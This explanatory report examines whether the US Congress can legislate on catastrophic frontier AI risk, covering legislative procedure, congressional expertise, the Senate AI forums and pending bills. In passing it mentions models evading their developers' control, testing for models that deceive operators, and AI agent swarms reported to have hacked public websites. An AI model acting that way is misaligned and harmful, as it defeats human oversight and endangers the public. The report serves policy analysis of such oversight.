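# Can the US Congress Legislate on Frontier AI Risk?

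## What "capacity to legislate" means

Since 2023, members of the US Congress have held forums and hearings on advanced artificial intelligence and introduced a growing number of bills. As of early December 2026, they had not passed a law that deals with the catastrophic risks of the most capable systems, and people who follow the subject disagree about whether Congress can write and pass a competent one.

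Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders in September 2026 that "Congress cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Others also want a law but doubt that this Congress or the next could produce a good one. President Donald Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson see no need for a law. People in this debate often misunderstand each other because "Congress can't legislate on AI" can mean that members know too little, can't agree, act too slowly, or don't want to legislate.

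Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a handful of companies build. Frontier AI risk is the chance that such models cause catastrophic harm, for example through cyberattack, biological weapons or loss of human control. A statute needs something more exact. One attempt is in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, put forward in July 2026. In the summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

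- help, not otherwise publicly available, with a cyber weapon or a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear one
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

California already has a statute on frontier models with nearly the same thresholds, according to the text Counsel Stack reproduces. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill instead defines its scope by the system, covering any model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to Biometric Update. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. A joint resolution goes through the same process as a bill, so correcting a wrong number would require repeating that process.

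### The route of a bill

A member of either chamber introduces a bill, which goes first to a committee, a panel of members from both parties that handles a set subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue. The chair, who always belongs to the majority party, chooses which ones to take up, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). A chosen bill may get a hearing, where outside witnesses testify, and then a markup, where the committee votes on changes and on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. In the House, a bill that covers several subjects can go to several committees, each of which can work only on its own part.

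A bill that clears committee joins a calendar, and many bills on it never come up during the two years that a Congress lasts. Floor time, meaning time for debate in the full chamber, is scarce, and in the House the majority party's leaders generally decide which bills get it. They can use a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting to pass a bill. Or they can have the Rules Committee, where their party holds nine of the thirteen seats, set terms for a bill that then needs only a simple majority. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026 and none had reached the House floor by mid-September. One of them would have required developers of advanced AI to report incidents and accept outside audits.

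The committee stage and the floor schedule are both veto points, stages at which someone can stop a bill. The Senate adds the best-known one, the filibuster. Debate on most questions in the Senate has no time limit, and a simple majority cannot impose one, so opponents can keep a bill from a final vote by prolonging the debate or threatening to. As a result, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to reach a final vote. To end debate through a procedure called cloture, 16 senators sign a motion, and the Senate votes on it two session days later. If 60 agree, the chamber may spend up to 30 more hours on the bill. Final passage then takes a simple majority. Supporters often need 60 votes twice, once to bring the bill up and again to end debate on it, and each round takes days of floor time even when they have the votes.

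Both chambers must then agree to identical text, either by sending versions back and forth or by appointing a conference committee to negotiate one. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. According to the Congressional Research Service, overrides are so rare that Congress typically has to accommodate the president's position earlier in the process. This matters for frontier AI because Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027 under a president who opposes AI regulation, and a bare majority falls well short of both 60 senators and two-thirds of each chamber. Any bill still pending when the old Congress ends lapses, and its sponsors have to start over.

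### Two ways round, and preemption

Reconciliation is a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass certain bills by simple majority. It limits the hours of debate, so ending debate doesn't require 60 votes. The Byrd rule restricts what these bills can contain. Any senator can object to a provision that changes neither spending nor revenue, or whose budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to its real purpose. If the presiding officer sustains the objection, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025).

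A requirement that companies test their models before release would probably not qualify for reconciliation, since it has little to do with the federal budget. Money for a federal testing laboratory would have a better chance. Reconciliation is fairly common, though. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* counts 23 reconciliation bills that have become law since 1980 and four that presidents vetoed.

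The other route is a must-pass bill, one that Congress renews every year, such as the defense authorization. Members often attach unrelated measures to it, which is easier in the Senate because its rules do not usually require amendments to concern the bill's subject. An AI provision that could never win floor time by itself can pass this way. It is also harder for the president to veto, since that would mean vetoing the whole bill. But the bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate, and the leaders who negotiate its final text can drop the AI provision.

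Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, comes up in nearly every AI bill because several states have acted where Congress has not. It varies in strength. A federal floor sets a national minimum and leaves stricter state laws in force, while the 2025 moratorium proposal, which the Senate rejected 99–1, would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The draft that Trahan and Obernolte circulated in June 2026 falls between the two. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

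### Capacity, will and output

Legislative capacity is the ability of Congress, as distinct from its willingness, to understand a problem, agree on a law and pass it in time. Political scientists tend to define the term by its inputs. Bolton and Thrower define it as a legislature's resources and policymaking powers, according to a summary by the University of Chicago Center for Effective Government. They argue that Congress is willing to stand up to presidents but lacks "the means and opportunity". Kevin Kosar of the R Street Institute, a think tank, included people, committees and the procedures that bring bills to the floor. Kosar (2020) also told a House committee, in *Testimony on Congressional Capacity SCOMC*, that capacity affects the performance of Congress "greatly, but not entirely". People in the AI debate often overlook that qualification and treat the absence of a law as proof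 of incapacity.

On a single subject, capacity can be judged by whether those resources and powers give members enough knowledge, agreement and time to legislate. Knowledge means that members and their staff can define what they are regulating and judge whether a rule would work. They don't each need to be able to train a model. Agreement means enough votes at every point where a bill can be blocked. Timeliness means that the law takes effect before the harm it addresses, which is a stricter test than passage. For example, most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from early December 2026, would start 18 months after enactment. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the strongest of the current bills but describes that delay as its biggest problem.

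In practice these parts are hard to separate. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2020) blame Congress's failure to renew government programs on time on the committee system, which in their view does not process information well enough to turn it into policy. Most observers blame the divide between the parties. If Lewallen, Theriault and Jones are right, some failures that look like disagreement begin with a lack of knowledge, and better-informed committees would help more than further bargaining between party leaders.

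The quality of the laws Congress passes is a separate question from whether it can pass them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, raised this kind of concern about a proposed federal framework for frontier AI. The framework's provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on "severe risk", which it does not define. There are also no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI systems that improve their own successors). The framework would leave CAISI, a federal AI testing center, to develop these methods later with the companies being tested. The Institute cites a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents as a precedent. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

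Will is the hardest of these to separate from capacity. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Speaker said companies "can self-police" and the president said he already had the powers he needed. If a frontier AI bill fails while both hold these views, the failure could mean that Congress was unable to legislate or that it chose not to.

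Whether a bill blocked by the Speaker shows a lack of capacity depends on what most members want. If most share the Speaker's view, the House has made a choice, and the unpassed bill is not evidence about its capacity. Critics who think the choice reckless are disputing the members' judgment. If most members would vote for the bill and the Speaker keeps it off the floor, the House cannot carry out its will. That is a failure of agreement, even though it comes from one person's preference. (A majority can force a vote through a discharge petition with 218 signatures, but few petitions get that many.) The same goes for a bill that has majorities in both chambers but not the two-thirds needed to override a veto. A veto is the Constitution at work and not a defect of Congress, but it still counts here because the question is what Congress can enact under the rules it actually has.

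Leaders' reluctance can also hide other obstacles. If a bill would still lack the votes of 60 senators, or a definition that a regulator could apply, even after the Speaker and the president changed their minds, the problem is one of capacity as well as will. The leaders also disagreed with one another. Roll Call reported that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was working on an AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that same week, while the Republican Thom Tillis wanted industry to write its own rules first and Congress to put some of them into law afterwards. In Tillis's view, if no bill passed in 2026, that would mean only that industry still needed time to write its rules.

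The will to legislate also depends partly on knowledge. A leader who dismisses warnings because nobody in Congress can check them is unwilling partly because Congress lacks capacity, unlike a leader who has weighed the evidence and judged the warnings unconvincing.

### The pessimists' argument

People who doubt that Congress can handle frontier AI risk usually rely on some mixture of four premises:

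1. Congress does not understand the technology.
2. Congress cannot agree.
3. Congress moves too slowly.
4. When Congress does act, it may remove state rules without replacing them.

Their conclusion is that the country should not count on Congress to legislate well on frontier AI risk. Any one of the first three premises, if true, would be enough to prevent a good law, so an optimist has to rebut all three. If the fourth is true, a Congress that overcomes its other problems could leave the public less protected than a deadlocked one would, which gives anyone who values the state laws a reason to prefer deadlock.

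The usual reply to the first premise is that Congress legislates on medicines and aircraft without mastering either, because it can draw on outside experts and leave technical detail to an agency. Against the second, Solender observes that the parties still cooperate on large bills, most often after a crisis, and *Congress at work*, a study that draws on interviews with long-serving lawmakers and senior staff, argues more generally that Congress can still take transformative action. Against the third, a law can give a regulator emergency powers at once and let it update the details without a new vote. These replies can conflict, because an agency still has to answer the technical questions Congress delegates to it, and waiting for its definitions is part of what makes a law late.

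One objection to the fourth premise is that whether a bill leaves a gap depends on its text, and sponsors who favor preemption say they are replacing state rules. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte presented the FRONTIER Act as one national standard in place of a "patchwork" of state ones. A Senate draft from September 2026 would have overridden state AI laws but also let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Hashim and colleagues count three serious frontier AI bills as of December, including a revised FRONTIER Act, and none would preempt stronger state laws. The word "may" in the premise is therefore important, because only some bills carry this danger and readers have to check each one.

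Some people reject the question because they think Congress should not legislate here at all, so they don't see an unpassed bill as a failure. The vice president praised this approach on 29 September 2026, when the administration announced an accord with AI companies and said it preferred working with them to regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Six companies signed: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. In early December they agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. Few statutes reach their first deadline so soon after they are announced. But the pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) pointed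 out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

State legislatures can keep regulating AI while Congress does nothing, and a general override of their laws takes an act of Congress. People who oppose new federal rules may therefore be content with inaction if they can accept state rules, but if they oppose those too, they need a bill, which must get past the same veto points as any other.

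## Does Congress know enough about AI?

The pessimists' first premise is that Congress does not understand the technology. They complain that when a company tells a committee that a safety test is unworkable, or that a definition would cover every start-up in the country, nobody who works for Congress can check. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, hears from congressional staff whose boss wants to do something on AI but has given them no other direction, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Hammond thinks technical talent is scarce in general and even scarcer on the right.

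### Where Congress gets technical advice

From 1972 to 1995 Congress had an agency to advise it on technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Committee chairs requested studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. The office produced about 750 publications, from full assessments to workshop proceedings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). It cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Congress stopped funding it during Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government.

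The Congressional Research Service, which writes reports for members, survived. So did the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which took on some of the OTA's work. GAO published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, fewer than one a year. In 2019, at Congress's direction, it set up a science and technology team with 49 staff and announced plans for 140. The team now has more than 100. Kosar, now at the American Enterprise Institute, calls it "better than nothing" but doesn't think it replaces the OTA.

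Members also get expertise from outside organizations. TechCongress places technologists in their offices, and the Horizon Fellowship sends specialists in emerging technology to Congress and federal agencies. Hammond's think tank trains mid-career staff and helps run a program that takes senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Some critics say such fellowships too often have links to the industry. Kosar thinks they do good, especially when fellows stay in government, but asks why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself".

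Companies supply much of the rest through briefings and lobbying. Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, according to figures in Transformer. That is slightly more than the OTA's last budget in today's money, though it covers lobbying on every subject. What companies tell Congress is not necessarily wrong. Hammond's example is Nvidia, which employs many chip experts but also earns its revenue from the chips that export rules restrict. Staff without an independent adviser will have trouble separating a company's expertise from its financial interest.

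### Reviving the office

Supporters of a new OTA want someone inside Congress who can tell members what lobbyists leave out. Reviving the office would be legally easy, because Congress never repealed the statute that created it. Congress would have to fund the office and re-establish its board of legislators and outside advisory council. Zach Graves, who made the case for a revival with Kosar in 2018, estimates it would now cost closer to $100 million a year than $45 million. Graves also thinks the office would need a different design, because committees matter less in Congress than they did in the 1990s.

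The Congressional Research Service lists critics' complaints about the old office. Some found its reports biased or expensive, or thought it served only a narrow group of members. In the debate over closing it, its opponents mainly argued that it duplicated work other bodies could do. Others said it took too long to scope a study, gather opinions and publish, which is a serious problem for a technology that changes within months. But this kind of office may not have to be slow. Germany kept its equivalent, which published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT came out.

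A revived office would also be politically vulnerable. Congress closed the OTA by leaving it out of a spending bill, and a later majority that disliked the new office's findings could do the same. Even initial funding has been hard to get. In 2019 the House voted $6 million for the OTA, but the final spending act contained nothing for it. A study that Congress had commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration did not consider reviving the OTA, because Congress had already spent years building up GAO. It recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and adding a small office for a congressional science adviser.

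Kosar argues that Congress lacks expertise by choice. It sets the size and budget of its support agencies, which account for a tiny share of federal spending. But voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians will argue for more. If Kosar is right, ignorance is a poor excuse for Congress as an institution, and part of its apparent incapacity is a lack of will.

Whoever chose to leave Congress uninformed, though, members who draft a bill in 2027 will still lack knowledge. The GAO team has taken about seven years to roughly double in size and is still short of its target, and no single member can hire a national advisory staff. Even if Congress changed its mind tomorrow, it would have to write its first frontier AI law with roughly the advice it has now.

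### What senators heard in public hearings

Members ordinarily learn about a subject through hearings. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Blumenthal held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, picked out passages of one to six lines from 15 hours of testimony, and grouped them into themes.

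Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and at one point puts the number at 10 of 16. But the study's appendix lists 21 witnesses, of whom 11, a narrow majority, had a current tie to the industry. Eight of those 11 are labeled only "tech industry", and the other three combine that label with academia or ethics research. Two more witnesses used to work in the industry. The labels are also a poor guide to what a witness wanted. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning whom Leach counts as partly industry, had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems.

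According to Leach, industry witnesses put forward three beliefs that senators then took up:

- AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that its tools might one day help cure cancer but could not yet do so. At the next hearing Blumenthal named curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the qualification.
- Nobody can stop AI. Blumenthal said of a pause in development that he didn't think it was going to happen.
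- American companies build technology that carries American values, so regulation should be light. Leach calls this AI nationalism. One chief executive warned the subcommittee against adopting the Chinese model, which he contrasted with a "market-driven" American one.

The lost qualification about cancer is good evidence that a senator's understanding can be cruder than the testimony behind it. In other cases, it is less clear who influenced whom. Leach quotes both an Nvidia executive and Senator Cory Booker comparing AI to a genie out of its bottle, but Booker made the comparison at the first hearing and the executive at the third. Leach did the coding alone and gives quotations without counts, so readers cannot tell how common each belief was.

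The study also starts from a critical position. Leach holds that AI models copy and predict but do not learn, and treats the belief in large benefits as a misunderstanding without testing whether it is true. Someone who expects those benefits could read the same transcripts as evidence that senators were well informed. Whatever Blumenthal thought about a pause, he and Hawley, who led the subcommittee together, drafted a framework for regulating AI, so industry's arguments had not persuaded them to leave it unregulated.

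### The AI Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat and then the Senate majority leader, thought the usual committee process was not enough on its own. He formed a working group with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. In the summer of 2023 they held three briefings for senators. The third was the first classified briefing for the whole Senate devoted only to AI. In the autumn they held nine closed sessions called AI Insight Forums.

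The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually known as the roadmap, gives two reasons for the format. AI did not fit within any one committee's jurisdiction, and the four senators wanted candid debate among experts who rarely met. According to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, Schumer added that Congress had a long record and plenty of expertise in health or defense but not in AI. He also hoped to do "years of work in just months", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate Working Group's AI Policy Roadmap Calls for $32B Funding Boost*.

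More than 150 experts took part. The roadmap's appendix names them session by session, and some came more than once:

| Date in 2023 | Subject | Experts listed |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Inaugural forum | 31 |
| 24 October | Supporting US innovation | 21 |
| 1 November | Workforce | 15 |
| 1 November | High-impact uses | 16 |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
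| 29 November | Transparency, explainability and copyright | 19 |
| 6 December | Safeguarding against AI risks | 17 |
| 6 December | National security | 21 |

The first forum brought together Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, Altman and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with union presidents, civil rights leaders and a few researchers. The working group invited every senator and relevant staff, but only the four organizers could ask questions, according to MeriTalk. Schumer later said that over 70 senators had attended at least one forum. That is a large share of the chamber, though attending one of nine forums is a low standard for participation.

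Catastrophic risk had one session, on the morning of 6 December. In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Today's Bipartisan AI Insight Forums*, Schumer described it as a discussion of how to guard against "doomsday scenarios". The guests held sharply different views. Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, had both signed the pause letter. Malo Bourgon ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the danger of losing control of AI. Jared Kaplan came from Anthropic and Aleksander Madry from OpenAI. The guests also included Andrew Ng, who runs an AI investment firm, Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Janet Haven of Data & Society, an institute that studies technology's social effects.

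According to the one-paragraph official summary of that session, some participants were very optimistic and others feared severe harm. They agreed on the need for more research, including standard baselines for assessing risk, and several wanted to keep the focus on harms AI was already causing.

The senators in the room therefore learned that the experts disagreed, which gave them little to put in a statute. An in-house office could have explained the disagreement better, but it could not have settled it, because some of the knowledge Congress lacked at the end of 2023 did not exist.

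### The 2024 roadmap

The four senators published their 31-page roadmap on 15 May 2024. Its most concrete request was for federal spending on non-defense AI innovation to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, a target the senators took from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Press accounts sometimes gave a smaller figure. *Senators urge $32 billion in emergency spending on AI* (Jalonick, 2024) reported $32 billion over three years, but the figure in the roadmap is clearly annual.

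On frontier risk the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group mostly gave the committees questions to answer. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, and the senators noted that nobody agreed on its definition or on how to tell when it had arrived. They asked committees to define it with the help of experts, estimate how likely it was and how dangerous it would be, and then develop a policy framework. They also asked committees to:

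- work out when the law should require companies to have a model evaluated before release
- consider rules based on what a system can do, with proxy measures where tests of its abilities fall short
- decide when, if ever, export controls should apply to powerful AI systems
- decide when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does with nuclear secrets

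These are sensible questions, and the bills of 2026 still depend on the answers to the first two. But the forums were supposed to help the Senate answer them. In the meantime, the roadmap restrained companies only by encouraging them to test their systems thoroughly and not to release any that failed industry standards.

The senators' approach clearly illustrates Kosar's argument. They asked for money to build technical knowledge in the executive branch, including funds for the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI), but not for technical staff for Congress itself. They hoped that committees would keep seeking outside advice.

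### The critics and the replies

Industry groups liked the roadmap but most civil-society groups did not, according to *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024), which collected reactions the day after its release. Thirteen organizations then wrote a "shadow report", *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (Friends of the Earth, 2024). They objected that Schumer had held no forum in public, that 41% of participants had ties to the tech industry, and that a year's work had produced no commitment to regulate.

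#### Closed doors

The complaint about secrecy has lasted longest. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue that holding the meetings behind closed doors contributed to the legislation's failure, because neither the press nor the public came to understand the proposals or why they mattered. They had asked Schumer in June 2023 to open the meetings. They also point out that even the 9/11 Commission held public hearings on national security.

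Senator Chuck Schumer's office did publish participants' written submissions in *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, and the roadmap's appendix links to many more such statements. But Schumer defended the forums as a place where people answered each other instead of making speeches, and those exchanges have no full official record. A committee aide starting in 2027 can read what Bengio and Casado prepared, but not how either of them responded when challenged.

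It is harder to show that openness would have saved the bills. The hearings Leach studied were public, with recordings and transcripts, and Congress passed no frontier AI law after those either.

#### Industry's weight

Schumer replied that the forums were balanced, with civil rights, labor and creative leaders "sitting right next to" executives. The guest list partly supports both sides. At the first forum, which had the most famous guests, 16 of the 31 participants came from technology companies, counting Gates. At the session on catastrophic risk, only six of the 17 came from technology companies or firms that invest in them. Industry had more seats than any other interest but not a majority overall. Since much of the expertise on frontier models is inside the companies that build them, Congress would have found it hard to avoid some imbalance without its own advisers.

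#### Few guardrails

The heads of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the forums "a stalling tactic" that used up time in which Congress might have passed a law. Haven, who had attended the risk session, dismissed the roadmap as full of things for Congress to "consider" or "explore". According to *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024), Schumer answered that he had meant the roadmap only to inform the committees that write legislation.

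Two months later, the Commerce and Homeland Security committees marked up AI bills, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Commending Efforts*. Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that also had complaints about the roadmap, still valued the forums as education because he thought senators would make policy mistakes without a baseline of knowledge. The forums may have given them that baseline, but nobody tested what senators knew before and after.

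#### Catastrophic risk

Critics of the passages on catastrophic risk disagreed about whether the senators had done too much or too little. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, thought they had given too much room to "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks" and objected to the ideas about export controls and classified models. The text supports the opposite criticism, since it would have placed no duty on any developer of frontier models.

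Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security made a narrower criticism, praising the focus on what systems can do and the attention to export controls but wanting the senators to urge Congress to clarify who is liable when a model has dangerous biological capabilities. The working group's best defense is that the experts it consulted had not agreed on the size of the danger. That explains why it proposed no detailed safety standard, but it is a weaker reason for not proposing that developers report their own test results, because such reports are one way to reduce the uncertainty.

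#### Spending

Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned that the $32 billion could subsidize some of the richest companies in the world. Schumer stressed that the figure had support from both parties and that Young and Rounds feared the United States would fall behind without it. The priorities included public research and government testing as well as help for industry, so the size of any subsidy would have depended on how Congress divided the money.

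#### Who ended the talks

Schumer had hoped for legislation by the end of 2024. On 10 December he told the Senate that he and Speaker Johnson had agreed that committees should keep working toward that goal, but that Senate Republicans had walked away after the November election (Congressional Record, 2024). The National Association of Counties' *Congress makes incremental progress on AI policy* supports him on the timing. The talks had reportedly collapsed by early December because key lawmakers preferred to wait for the new Congress and administration. But Schumer had controlled the Senate's floor schedule throughout, and in May 2024 the shadow report criticized him for not yet having brought an AI bill to the floor.

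Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) traces the failure to a few Republican senators, among them Ted Cruz, who was about to take over the Commerce Committee. They kept several AI measures out of the year's must-pass bills. One was Young's bill with the Democrat Maria Cantwell to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. Industry and members of both parties supported it, and Young said nobody had ever raised a substantive objection. Cruz saw it as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. Another briefing would probably not have changed his mind, and the bill he helped block would have made the government's main source of independent knowledge about frontier models more secure.

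## Can Congress agree on a law in time?

The pessimists' second and third premises are that Congress cannot agree and that it moves too slowly. Hawley and Blumenthal's proposals are a good test of both, because the senators come from opposite parties and have worked on the same problem since 2023.

### From licensing to testing

On 8 September 2023 they announced a framework, an outline of what a law should do, without statutory text. Its main proposal, in the version Sen. Blumenthal's office published, was a license. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models (GPT-4 was the example), or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. They would have to test models before deployment, manage risks and report harmful incidents, and the body could audit them. The framework also covered:

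- liability, with lawsuits open to both the oversight body and private individuals, and no protection for AI under Section 230, the law that shields websites from suits over what their users post
- export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries
- disclosure of a model's training data, limits and accuracy, labels on deepfakes, and a public database of incidents
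- a right to human review when AI makes a decision about someone, and strict limits on generative AI for children

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Hawley introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, with Blumenthal on 29 September 2025, 21 months after that target.

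The bill is much narrower. The Department of Energy would have 90 days from enactment to set up a testing program for any system that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use would have to take part, starting when they take steps toward a training run. The department could demand the code, the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It would attack each model in classified tests, as a skilled adversary might, to estimate how likely the model is to escape control, deceive its operators or threaten critical infrastructure. A developer that refused to take part could not release the system, even as a free download, and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

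The bill doesn't require models to pass the tests, so a developer that cooperates fully could release a system that did badly. The senators' 2023 framework called for companies to get permission, but their 2025 bill would require only testing at first. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing requirements, and Congress would need to pass a second law to adopt it. The bill omits the framework's provisions on liability, exports, disclosure and consumers. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Hawley later took up liability separately, promoting a coming bill on attacks by AI agents at a hearing on 30 September 2026.

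Testing first makes sense for a Congress short of expertise, and the bill's stated purpose is to give members data before they write rules. But this takes time. If the next Congress enacted the bill at the start of March 2027, the program would have to exist by the end of May, and the plan would arrive in late February 2028, a presidential election year.

The threshold could become outdated as well. Training methods keep improving, so developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability, and a system trained with fewer than 10²⁶ could become dangerous. Only a joint resolution could then change the number. The definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" is too broad. It includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that answers in the wrong language would count. That matters less, because the definition affects what the testers measure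 and not whom the department can fine.

The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. AIP's bill tracker entry, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, listed only one cosponsor, from Blumenthal's party. In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* still listed the committee referral as the latest action. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

Meanwhile, Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 asking developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Hawley told Roll Call in September that the administration was already doing some of what the bill would do, though informally, and that a law would make sure it continued.

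### The votes in the next Congress

The Democratic caucus will have 56 seats in the next Senate (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*). That includes two senators who caucus with the party (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). In the House, Democrats had 260 seats and Republicans 173 on 3 December (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). Louisiana fills the last two seats in runoffs on 12 December (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*).

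| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |

These figures assume that every member votes and that every Democrat votes yes. Winning both Louisiana seats would reduce the 30 to 28. Each Democrat who votes no raises the number of Republicans needed by one, and some Democrats would probably oppose a strict bill. Many of the new Democratic senators are moderates from Republican-leaning states such as Kansas and Texas, according to *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (MPR News, 2026). *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) reports that lawmakers are divided over AI even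 within their own parties.

Four Republicans is still a low number by recent standards, and Hawley would be one of them for a bill like S. 2938. The election also removes two obstacles. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, will control the House schedule in place of Johnson. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would ordinarily become its chair. She has called for strong federal standards and independent testing, and published a framework on catastrophic AI risks in October 2026, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

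A presidential veto is the bigger obstacle. A bill that only just overcame a filibuster would have 60 votes in the Senate, seven short of an override. To override a veto, supporters would need a quarter of the Senate's 44 Republicans and about a sixth of House Republicans to vote against a president of their own party. The next Congress could probably agree on a bill that Trump is willing to sign, but it probably could not override his veto unless something changed Republicans' minds first.

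### September 2026

In early September 2026, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could endanger humanity. Members of Congress from both parties responded within days. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a joint safety bill the following week. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote on S. 2938. According to Solender, they cited swarms of AI agents that had hacked into public websites and argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

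In the House, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require powerful frontier models to have a "kill switch" that a person can activate, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown. The bill would give the government a way to stop a dangerous system but, unlike S. 2938, would do little to identify dangerous systems beforehand, so the two bills would work better together than alone.

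Outside groups asked for more than either bill contains. A coalition letter dated 16 September, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), called for binding standards set by government, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

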